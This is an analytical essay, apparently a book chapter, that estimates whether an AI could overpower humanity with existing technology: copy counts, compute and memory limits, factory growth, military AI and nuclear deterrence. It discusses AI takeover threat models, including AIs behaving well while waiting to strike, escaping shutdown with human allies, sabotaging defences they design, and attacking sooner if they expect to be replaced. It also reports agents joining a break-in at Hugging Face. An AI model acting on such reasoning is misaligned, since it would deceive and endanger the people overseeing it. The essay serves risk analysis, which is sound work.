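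The side with more of the same weapons has won many wars. In the Second World War, the United States built about 300,000 military aircraft and Germany about 120,000, although German designs were often just as advanced. For an AI, the questions are how large an advantage in speed or numbers it could get and how soon.

### Karnofsky's case

The best-known version of this reply is Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. By "defeat" he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He thinks superintelligence and advanced weapons would make this easier but that neither is necessary. His case starts with an AI that has no body but is about as capable as a person, and can do any job a person could do remotely from a computer.

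Creating such a system would take far more computation than running it. Karnofsky bases his figures on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He assumes that training takes 10^30 operations and that each copy then needs 10^14 operations per second. If the developer used as much computation again to run copies, it would get

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of work, or about 300 million years.

The developer could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

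Karnofsky expects the number of AI copies to grow from there. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on the same chips, which might soon bring the population into the billions. Their owners would do much of this because it would be profitable. Over time AIs would work throughout the economy, perhaps operating robots and military drones, and would mostly behave well while they waited for an opportunity. They would also need somewhere safe from shutdown, which human allies could rent or buy for them. Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation through the internet. He thinks we should worry about them even though they could not touch anything on Earth.

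If each of the 300 million copies earned $50,000 a year, together they would earn $15 trillion, more than a tenth of the world's output. That total is probably far too high unless the economy also grew quickly, because so many new workers would push down the pay for every job they could do.

The argument depends heavily on coordination. Karnofsky assumes that the AIs work together against people, and leaves why they would to other essays. He rejects the objection that many companies and governments would have their own AIs, because he thinks what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans. That is true only if nearly all the AIs are on the same side. If half of them stayed loyal to people, the other half would face opponents as fast and numerous as themselves, who would also have most of the world's factories and armies.

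### Checking the number of copies

The figure of 300 million is one guess divided by another, so a tenfold error in either changes it tenfold. Karnofsky assumes that running a copy takes about a tenth of the computation in Cotra's central estimate, and that the training run uses about ten times as much computation as her central estimate of what would be possible in 2036. If both guesses are too favourable by a factor of ten, the developer could run about 3 million copies for a year, still more than the number of people in the US armed forces. Karnofsky says that using her central estimates throughout would strengthen his case, but at a later date.

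The number of copies that could run at once also depends on how long training took. Hardware that took a year to train the model could run 300 million copies at once, while hardware that took 100 days could run more than a billion.

Either would be an enormous amount of hardware. Doing 10^30 operations in a year would take more than 30 million H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, running at their full rated speed. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which makes AI chips with Google, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026.

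Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, which broadly agrees with Karnofsky about the danger, objects that his calculation leaves out memory. OpenAI reportedly trained the language model GPT-3 on 1,024 chips. Nintil calculates that those chips could perform enough operations to run about 125,000 copies of it. But GPT-3's weights, the numbers it learned in training, take up 350 gigabytes, and each chip holds at most 32, so all the chips together have room for only about 90 sets of weights. Nintil accepts that future improvements in efficiency could allow a hundred times as many copies, but not hundreds of millions.

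This objection is too strong, because identical copies can share one set of weights. The chips load each part of the model once and use it for many conversations before loading the next. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives figures for Kimi K2.6, an open model whose weights take up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips can hold 26 sets of these weights, but in theory it reaches its full output with about 870 conversations sharing a single set. For a request of 8,000 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words, each conversation needs only about 0.3 gigabytes of its own.

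Memory is a more serious limit for workers that have to keep track of a lot of information. With requests of 25,000 tokens, the same rack reaches its full output at about 130 conversations. Epoch AI estimates that all the Nvidia chips of this generation that existed at the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion tokens a second on short requests, but only 500 million on requests of 128,000 tokens. That is enough for between 14 million and 570 million streams of text at 35 tokens a second each, which is about ten times as fast as a person speaks.

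Karnofsky's number is therefore plausible as a count of AIs running at once, though each one may not do as much work as a human. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated the number of "human-equivalent" workers, considering only tasks that AI could already do. According to Epoch AI's summary, the estimate was tens of millions, but only for a narrow set of tasks. A year later, Epoch AI reported that the hardware that companies are building could support more AI agents than the United States has workers.

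Most of those chips also have customers already. In its study of chip capacity, Epoch AI found that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply only 3.4-fold. An AI that wanted the hardware would have to outbid those customers or take it without their noticing.

### An AI with no new science

Nintil's essay limits what the AI can use more than Karnofsky does. It assumes, as pessimists about technology do, that nanotechnology can do no more than biology already does and that no scientific discovery will greatly strengthen the AI, so any weapons the AI designs will look familiar to today's engineers. It also assumes that the AI can manipulate people only as well as the best human con artist and can improve itself only a little. To separate ability from motive, the essay assumes that somebody has given the AI a harmful goal.

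Nintil still finds this AI dangerous, and illustrates why by imagining a version of Google whose employees communicate by telepathy, forget nothing and think 100 times as fast as other people. Real companies lose a lot of time because nobody can remember all of the software, people have to meet to share what they know, and experienced employees leave. Nintil thinks the imaginary Google could threaten humanity's existence if it had enough time, but the essay does not estimate how much it would need.

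The imaginary company has three advantages. Speed means each worker does more thinking in a day. Scale means there are many workers, all copies of the best one. Coordination means the workers share knowledge and aims. Each advantage is useful for different things and has different limits.

Speed matters most in a conflict with people who need time to decide. At 100 times human speed, an AI would have 800 hours to think, or 20 working weeks, while its opponents slept for eight hours. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) cite Robert Kennedy, who helped handle the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Kennedy believed that if the American government had been forced to decide within 24 hours, it would have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

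Thinking faster does not make the world more predictable, however. Nintil doubts that an AI could start a civil war in Brazil through a long chain of apparently unrelated events, because no one could build a model of society accurate enough to plan it. But an AI in a competition may need only a small advantage if it can use that advantage repeatedly. If better planning gives one side a 55% chance of winning each of 101 independent contests, that side has about an 84% chance of winning most of them.

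An AI could increase its numbers without lowering their quality, because copies of one model would all be equally able. A company that hires ten times as many engineers usually has to accept some weaker ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite research suggesting that this kind of decline in quality accounts for about half of the apparent loss in productivity when a field adds researchers.

The gain from coordination is harder to measure. If people spend a third of their working time on meetings and explanations, eliminating these would raise output by 50%, which is small compared with a tenfold gain in speed. But coordination also determines whether large numbers are an advantage in a conflict. A hundred million workers would not be much of a threat if they disagreed about what they wanted or couldn't keep a secret.

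Copies of an AI would start with the same knowledge, but they would need a way to share what each one learns on the job. If a million copies each wrote 1,000 tokens of notes a day, they would produce a billion tokens in total, and a copy with a 128,000-token context window could read only about 1/8,000 of them at once. Some copies would have to summarise the notes and decide which copies need them, which is much of what managers do. The developer could instead retrain the model on the notes so that every copy learns from them, but that takes time and computing power.

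### Ten million worker-years

Suppose an AI runs a million copies, each doing ten times as much work in a year as a good human worker. Together they supply

1,000,000 × 10 = 10 million worker-years every year.

A million copies working at ten times human speed would do the work of ten million people, which is roughly MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate of the world's research workforce. If "ten times" means ten times as fast per hour, the total is higher, because a person works about 2,000 hours a year and a computer can run for 8,760. The million copies would then supply about 44 million worker-years each year.

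Ten million people at normal speed would supply the same 10 million worker-years, but they could not do all the same work. If a proof takes one mathematician ten years and each step depends on the one before, a copy running at ten times human speed could finish it in a year. More mathematicians at normal speed would help only if they could work on different parts. Speed is therefore the more flexible advantage, because fast workers can do both jobs that divide into parts and jobs that don't.

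Research is harder to divide among workers than most work. Two identical car factories make twice as many cars as one, but a second research team that makes the same discovery as the first adds almost nothing, as Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the estimate that 100 times the research effort gives about 30 times the speed, which means speed is roughly proportional to effort raised to the power of 0.75. Doubling the present 10 million worker-years to 20 million would then make research about 1.7 times as fast.

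Copies of one AI could do better or worse than this. Good coordination would keep them from repeating one another's work. But they would also tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes, just as the ten alternative designs that an AI produces with one faulty model share that model's errors.

### Work that has to wait

The example also assumes that the copies can always get on with their work. In practice they would spend some of the time waiting for a delivery, a chemical reaction or a reply from a person. The effect of this follows from Amdahl's law, a formula that the computer architect Gene Amdahl's work on parallel computing made famous:

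overall speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/k)

Here f is the share of the original time that nobody can shorten, and k is how much faster the rest becomes.

Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 20 are unavoidable waiting. If an AI does the other 80 days of work ten times as fast, the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times as fast. If the AI works 100 times as fast, the project still takes nearly 21 days. The 20 days of waiting remain however fast the AI works, so the project can never go more than five times as fast.

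| Share of time that cannot be shortened | Speed-up if the rest is 10 times as fast | If it is 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Going from 10 times human speed to 100 times makes a large difference when waiting takes up 1% of a project's time and hardly any when it takes up half. In the GPT-5 protein project, the reactions took about five days out of six months. If everything else had been instantaneous, the project would have gone about 36 times as fast.

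Amdahl's law limits how soon a given project can finish, but not how much work gets done across all projects. A copy waiting for one experiment can work on another project. If there are enough projects, and enough laboratories for them, the million copies can still do ten million worker-years of useful work. That might be enough for an AI trying to make money, since it can run thousands of businesses at once, but it helps much less if the AI has to finish one particular factory before a government reacts.

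Nintil's own scenarios involve a lot of waiting. In one, an AI poses online as a reclusive founder with inherited money, hires a real person to represent the company, and eventually builds a factory run by robots. The AI could write the business plan in seconds, but it would still have to wait for people to accept jobs and for builders to construct the factory. Nintil also doubts that anyone could develop good robots without trial and error and experts on site. The essay concludes that without nanotechnology, an AI needs either human cooperation or a decent number of general-purpose robots before it has much of an advantage.

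Scarce equipment can limit progress in a similar way, even without any waiting. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines an economists' argument that applies to AI research because it needs both researchers and computing power for experiments. In the formula the paper considers, each can partly replace the other, but each further addition of one does less to make up for a shortage of the other. With one plausible setting, unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up progress only about 30 times if computing power stayed the same. That limit depends heavily on the setting, which economists have estimated mainly from ordinary industries, so it is weak evidence about AI research. Even a thirtyfold speedup would allow a decade of progress in four months.

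### What agents did in 2026

Speed and numbers should help earliest in attacks on computer systems, which involve little waiting on physical processes. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated with one another in July, and that about 700 joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

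This is good evidence that agents can coordinate in large numbers without anyone asking them to, which Karnofsky had to assume. It is weaker evidence for the wider coordination his argument needs, because one model produced about 95% of the activity and the agents were all trying to score well on the same kind of test. AIs from rival companies, working for different owners on different tasks, would have much less reason to cooperate.

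Attacks by people using AI also became more common in the autumn. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that these attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel. We would expect this if AI mostly adds speed and numbers to existing methods. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December don't fit this pattern, because they are new discoveries.

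Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. At 4.6-fold a year, capacity doubles about every five and a half months. This measures how much work the chips could do and is a poor guide to how good the work would be. The growth is also spread among everyone who buys chips, so it gives an advantage only to someone whose share is increasing.

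### How fast factories could multiply

Factories are at the other extreme, because almost everything about them takes physical time. They matter because an AI that could expand industry by itself, even using only familiar methods, would no longer be limited to what computers can do. In today's economy, building more factories does not help much unless there are more people to work in them. If AI can operate robots as well as people operate machines, factories can build the robots that work in them.

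*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast an economy in which AI and robots do the work could grow with no new technology beyond the AI itself. It uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as how much electricity and ore go into making aluminium and how much aluminium goes into an aircraft. Companion tables list the buildings and machines each industry uses. Binder replaces the workers with robots and computer chips, then calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together while supplying what the others need.

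The estimated doubling time is about a year, or well under two years including construction. Robots and chips are such a small part of the total that making them ten times as expensive would hardly change the result. Binder expects robots to be cheap anyway. A $30,000 robot that replaces a worker costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks if it works day and night.

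The main reason for the high rate is reinvestment. Suppose a group of factories can produce enough equipment in one year to duplicate itself, after allowing for repairs. If the owners reinvest everything, the group doubles in a year. If they reinvest half, it grows by 50% a year and doubles in about 20 months. Binder gives the same figure for an economy that reinvests half its output. People today consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out.

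MacAskill and Moorhouse reach a wider range, from months to a few years, using simpler calculations. One starts from the time it takes to build a power station or a high-tech factory, which is usually one to three years, though Tesla built its Shanghai factory in ten months. If automated factories can duplicate themselves in two years and owners devote three-quarters of them to doing so, their number doubles about every two and a half years. The other calculation is purely financial. A $100,000 robot that works around the clock might do the work of five people who each earn $50,000, and would pay for itself in less than six months even after running costs.

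| Estimate | Doubling time | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Binder, basic case | About 1 year | 2017 methods, AI does all the work, owners reinvest everything |
| Binder, with construction time | Well under 2 years | The same, with delays before new factories open |
| Binder, without fossil fuels | Nearer 2 years | Solar, batteries and nuclear power at today's costs |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, factories | About 2.5 years | Two years to duplicate a factory, three-quarters of them used for this |
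| MacAskill and Moorhouse, robots | Less than 6 months | Robots pay for more robots, and factories can supply them |

The six-month figure is the least useful for predicting output, because profits can't add robots without a factory that can make them. MacAskill and Moorhouse also mention fruit flies, which can double their total mass in less than a week, as a sign of how fast industry might eventually grow. But a factory that could grow that fast would be a new technology, so the example doesn't belong in this argument.

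Binder uses a version of Amdahl's law to answer the objection that some jobs will be hard to automate. If people still have to do one task in 20, all the workers freed from the other 19 can move to that one, and output can grow 20-fold before labour runs short. This matches the limit in the 5% row of the earlier table. At one doubling a year, the economy would take more than four years to reach it. Minerals are unlikely to stop growth sooner, since mining makes up only about 1% of output. Cheap oil, however, would run out after the economy had grown severalfold.

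Growth would start much more slowly than these doubling times suggest. Today's economy has many restaurants and offices but few robots, and too few of the machine tools needed to make them. Binder estimates that total production would take several years to double even if human-level AI arrived today. Electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

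Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* reports that robot production now doubles about every three years on average and can't grow much faster until new factories open. For humanoid robots, the tightest limit is the supply of high-precision reducers, which are gears that turn a motor's fast rotation into slow, strong movement. There are enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, around 30 times present production. At that rate, it would take 25 years to make one for each of the roughly 12.5 million American manufacturing workers, or five years if each robot did the work of five people. Epoch AI expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond. Factories can also use many robots that aren't humanoid.

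If the number of factories doubles every year, a head start gives a much smaller advantage than with the five-week doubling considered earlier. A four-month lead gives only about 26% more factories instead of ten times as many, and the leader has to be two years ahead to have four times as many.

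## Whether an advantage from existing technology would be decisive

Having four times as many factories as a rival is a large advantage but may not be decisive. The US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and American conventional forces are far superior. Even so, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told 80,000 Hours that there are real limits on what the United States can make Russia do. Russia can threaten to raise the risk of nuclear war over any issue it cares about enough.

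Defeating all opponents together can also be much harder than defeating each one separately. Suppose a leader has twice the forces of each of three rivals. The engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of combat during the First World War. In it, a side's fighting strength is the square of its numbers if the weapons are equally good and everyone can fire at everyone on the other side. The leader's strength is 4 and each rival's is 1, so the leader can defeat them one after another and still have a strength of 4 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 1 left. If the rivals fight together, their strength is 3² = 9, and the leader loses.

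An AI would also have to keep running after it had won, which is much harder than harming people. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current AI could help cause a nuclear war by speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information. The AI systems involved would probably lose the power stations and chip factories they depend on in such a war.

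### A thousand targets in a day

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 gives some idea of what AI adds to an existing military. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Palantir's AI-enabled system Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is about one every 86 seconds. If 20 officers had been on duty at all times to check the targets, each would have had less than half an hour per target.

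One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the city of Minab. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The cause is still in dispute. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, and Outlook India reports that Palantir sees no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

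If the reports about outdated intelligence are right, faster analysis could not have fixed the problem. A more intelligent system might have noticed that a record was old, but somebody would still have had to look at the site again. Striking faster also leaves less time to learn from mistakes. If 1% of the records are wrong, a force that strikes 1,000 targets a day hits about ten wrong ones on the first day. At 50 targets a day, it hits about one every two days, so people have a chance to find the fault before the next one.

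Speed did not settle the war quickly either. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), published in November, says that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and make it negotiate away its nuclear programme had not yet succeeded. An attacker with wider aims and no concern for casualties could have done more damage. But the United States and Israel had a very large advantage over a single country without nuclear weapons, and after more than eight months it had not been decisive.

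### Defenders with the same technology

In April 2025 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors published AI 2027, a scenario in which the US government comes to trust an AI that secretly has its own goals. In the worse of two endings, the AI kills almost everyone in 2030 with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote a long reply, which Kokotajlo (2025) reposted with comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*.

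Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay about where they are now. He argues that if technology advances fast enough to cure cancer and ageing by 2029, as it does in the scenario, the world's second-best AI should be able to install sensors and air filters in buildings.

He roughly estimates that cleaner indoor air might cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, telling infected people immediately to isolate might cut it by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system might cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together, these measures would cut spread by a factor of 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18. A person with measles infects about 15 others if nobody is immune, so with all three measures each case would lead to less than one new case on average, and the outbreak would die out.

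This works only if nearly everyone has the defences. If each measure covered a random half of the opportunities for infection, the three together would reduce the spread by a factor of 2.9 instead of 18, and each person with measles would still infect about five others.

Buterin makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. Software developers with good AI could find the flaws in their programs before release, and people could use their own AIs to check what a more persuasive AI tells them. He doesn't expect the defenders to win cleanly, but he argues that an AI with a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high chance of even partial failure might deter it from attacking.

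How well the risk of failure deters an AI from attacking depends on what it expects to happen if it doesn't attack. Suppose it values complete control at 100, its present position at 80 and a failed attack at 0. An attack is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 80%. But if it expects its owners to replace it soon, and therefore values its present position at 10, a chance above 10% is enough.

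The main answer to Buterin is that the defenders' technology would come from the same AIs. In the discussion below the essay, Abram Demski points out that if the best AIs are all allied, they could fail to produce a crucial defence, or produce a poor version of it. Tom Davidson thinks people might catch them, because a company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences, separately ask human experts, and become suspicious if the AI had missed a great idea. Kokotajlo doubts that enough people would agree on what the omission meant. He says outside experts could easily list reforms that OpenAI has not made, but this does not persuade most people that the company has bad intentions.

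Buterin's argument therefore depends on defences that the attacking AI does not design or operate. Governments may not be keeping their defences independent in this way. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) says that AI is already being integrated into nuclear systems, but that the safety and security frameworks to manage this do not exist.

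Kokotajlo also objects that a country could survive an attack and still lose the war. Even if France could protect its power grid from hackers, it would still have to defeat an army of robots from American and Chinese factories. This is a fair point about the scenario, in which industry grows extremely fast. But if the number of factories doubled only about once a year, the army would take years to build, and other countries could see it coming.

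### An AI that still needs people

An AI that killed everyone today would soon have trouble getting the electricity it needs to run. Gas-fired power stations would stop when their fuel ran out, and no one would be left to repair power lines after storms. Chip failures would be less urgent. If 9% of its chips failed each year and the AI could not make more, it would still have 39% of them after ten years and 6% after thirty.

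Robots could eventually do the repairs, but there are far too few now. Epoch AI's figures imply that factories make about 17,000 humanoid robots a year. If a minimal set of mines, power stations and workshops needed a million robots, making them would take about 60 years at that rate, or two years if factories made the 500,000 a year that the current supply of gears would allow.

dankrad, in *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, draws a hopeful conclusion from this dependence. Until an AI can replace people, it can pursue short-term goals that are safe for us even if its final goals are not, and researchers can use the time to study and correct it.

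However, an AI that was waiting for enough robots would also behave well, so researchers could learn little from its good behaviour about what it would do later. Waiting is risky for the AI, because its owners may retrain it or a rival may overtake it. But waiting may also help it, because people may come to depend more on AI. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) reports that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the operation of US critical infrastructure, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. If a power company can't run its grid without an AI, switching the AI off would also shut down the grid.

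The AI could also keep people alive and working, and rule them through their own institutions by turning them against one another, as dankrad suggests. Dictators already rule in a similar way. None of them could run a power station alone, but enough people obey them, often because each person expects the others to. Such a ruler is vulnerable to strikes and sabotage, and no dictator has ever controlled every country. So the need for human workers is a good reason to doubt that an AI would quickly exterminate us, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could gradually take control.

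### Nuclear deterrence

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) counts nine countries with nuclear weapons. If one of them gained a huge lead in AI, it could still face eight nuclear-armed opponents. Each relies on a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with devastating force after a nuclear attack, which makes attacking first suicidal as long as enough weapons would survive.

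An attacker could try to remove this capability by destroying all of the weapons at once, disabling the networks that carry orders to them, or shooting down the missiles in flight. In their 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in November 2025, Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, concluded that AI would help with each of these but probably would not end deterrence, though they stressed how uncertain this is.

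Their main reason is that the attacker has to be almost perfect. If an attack had an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 100 weapons, it would destroy all of them only 37% of the time. A single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. Defenders can also respond to better sensors, often cheaply, and some have arranged to retaliate even if an attack destroys their leadership.

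An attacker can't rehearse a disarming first strike against the real target, since a test would look like the start of a war. The strike therefore has to work the first time, even though it has a very large number of parts and some of them are controlled by an enemy who is trying to make the attacker's predictions wrong. Lalwani doubts that a president would simply believe an AI system that claimed to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were. AI may also make deception easier. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes analyst Edward Geist's argument that AI could be a "fog of war machine", which would hide forces better than it finds them.

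In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that disarming a nuclear rival has been too expensive rather than physically impossible. He thinks that by the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by about a factor of ten for whichever country led in AI. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so defence costs more than attack. If the interceptor cost only $100,000 and the missile still cost $1 million, defence would be cheaper.

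This example depends on the interceptor's price falling by a factor of 100. A tenfold fall would only make the interceptor cost the same as the missile, and even that looks optimistic on Pimpale's evidence, which comes from the financial accounts of two rocket companies. Research and administration, the work AI could most easily take over, make up about 50% to 70% of their spending. If AI did all of this work for free and other costs stayed the same, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. AI could also make components cheaper, but for a tenfold fall, those other costs would have to drop by two-thirds to four-fifths.

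Still, Pimpale's argument is a serious challenge to premise 4 of the exclusion argument. The hardware he has in mind mostly extends systems that people have already built or planned, so a country might gain a decisive advantage just by making familiar systems much more cheaply than its rivals. The country would need a long lead, because such projects take years and others would notice them. Pimpale says a country falling behind could build more weapons, sabotage the leader's AI projects or negotiate a treaty, though he doubts the leader would have much reason to sign one. Lalwani also accepts that a very sudden jump in AI could change the conclusion, since the defenders might not have time to respond.

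A belief that deterrence is failing could be dangerous even if it is wrong. Shanahan warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that if a rival could reliably find a country's missile submarines, that country could become less confident that it could retaliate. Countries might then put their weapons on higher alert or build more. According to Perry World House, nuclear powers are already putting more effort into deterrence than into cooperation. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026, and in March France announced plans for a larger arsenal.

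Deterrence is much less useful against an AI that takes control from inside, because a country can't use its missiles against an AI that runs in its own data centres and has the trust of its own officials. An AI that gained control of a nuclear state would also gain its nuclear deterrent against everyone else.

### How quickly people adopt AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that the economic and social effects of AI will take decades, however quickly the technology improves. They compare AI to electricity. Factory owners got little benefit from electric power for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because the large gains required rearranging whole factories around production lines.

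Availability is also a poor measure of use. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most of them used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One AI tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

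Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, keep the main claim after a year and a half of rapid progress. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. This gap matters for whether AI could gain a decisive advantage, because overpowering everyone else would be an extremely open-ended task.

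This is good evidence against a sudden transformation of the whole economy, but an AI or a government seeking power would need only a few organisations, such as an army or a large company, to adopt AI thoroughly. An AI that built new factories could arrange them around robots from the start, although it would still have to wait for permits and construction. The prediction about dangerous tasks is not holding up very well, given how quickly armies and infrastructure companies have adopted AI.

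Slow adoption may even help an attacker, because one organisation can be enough for an attack, while many of Buterin's defences, such as air filters, work only if most of the population has them. If adoption takes decades, these defences will be late too. Kapoor and colleagues come close to this point when they call resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI.

### Rival AIs and the length of a lead

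Even an AI that overcame these obstacles might face others nearly as capable as itself. Whether its lead would widen depends on how the AIs' power grows. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that if all AIs grow exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. He thinks the worst case is a sudden leap that lets whoever discovers it first find all the other improvements before anyone else.

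Suppose two AIs follow the same path six months apart, and each one's capability is proportional to 1/t, where t is the time left before the formula reaches infinity for that AI. When the leader has two years left, it is 1.25 times as capable as its rival. With six months left, it is twice as capable, and with one month left, it is seven times as capable. Real growth would have to level off before t reaches zero, but the lead could become very large first.

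Kokotajlo thinks defenders probably couldn't overcome a six-month lead. He would be more optimistic if several companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to delay a careful company by more than three months. Davidson replies that a six-month delay seems fine because building physical infrastructure takes years.

Whether Davidson or Kokotajlo is right depends on how fast the leader can turn its lead into something that rivals can't undo. Even a four-year monopoly on atomic bombs did not lead to world domination by the United States. A six-month lead gives the leader 41% more factories if they double in number every year, and 37 times as many if they double every five weeks. Davidson's answer is therefore better for an AI that has to expand with existing technology. Kokotajlo's worry applies more to hacking and persuasion, where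 an AI can act quickly without building anything.

Rivals could also try to shorten the lead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states would sabotage any country that came close to building a superintelligence, and that this threat could deter everyone from trying. Zvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, doubts that states would recognise the danger in time or risk acting on it. North Korea, for example, built nuclear weapons after betting correctly that nobody would go far enough to stop it. Zvi also questions what a few months of sabotage would achieve, though it might achieve a lot against a lead of only six months.

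Several AIs of similar strength would not protect people if they all worked together. Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the discussion of Buterin's essay, thinks that AIs with harmful goals might overthrow humanity together and divide the gains. The Hugging Face break-in showed that many copies of one model can cooperate, but it did not show that rival AIs would. Davidson asks why none of the AIs would make a deal with people instead. A single AI could expose the others, and people have courts and contracts that make their promises more believable than those of AIs planning to break the law. Finnveden doubts that people would offer AIs enough.

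If five AIs each had an independent 20% chance of exposing the plot, the chance that at least one would do so would be 67%. But Demski notes that even hundreds of AI companies would use similar training methods and data. If their AIs all made the same choice, the chance of exposure would stay at 20%.

### What new technology would change

Some of these obstacles would also stop an actor that had invented something new, while others apply mainly to an actor limited to existing technology:

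| Obstacle | Would it also stop a holder of new technology? |
|---|---|
| Defenders with the same technology | Only after they copied the invention or found a defence against it |
| Dependence on people | Not if the technology could replace human industry |
| Nuclear deterrence | Yes, unless the technology could prevent retaliation |
| Slow adoption | Much less, if the holder could build and use the technology alone |
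| Rival AIs | Yes, if they were close behind, but a shorter lead might be enough |

The kind of technology matters too. A molecular factory that could copy itself in a few hours would free an AI from human suppliers, but its owner would still have to use it to make defences against the missiles other countries already have, which might take only weeks if Drexler's figures are right. A new weapon that could disarm every nuclear power would still leave an AI dependent on human electricians.

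Rivals may be the hardest obstacle to invent a way around because they can also invent things, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did with 3-SAT and cryptography.

An AI's dependence on people and the slow adoption of technology protect us mainly against an actor limited to existing technology. Both protections will weaken as companies install more robots and give more of their work to AI, even if nothing new is invented. An AI that could not survive without people in 2026 might later be able to, using machines that engineers already know how to build.
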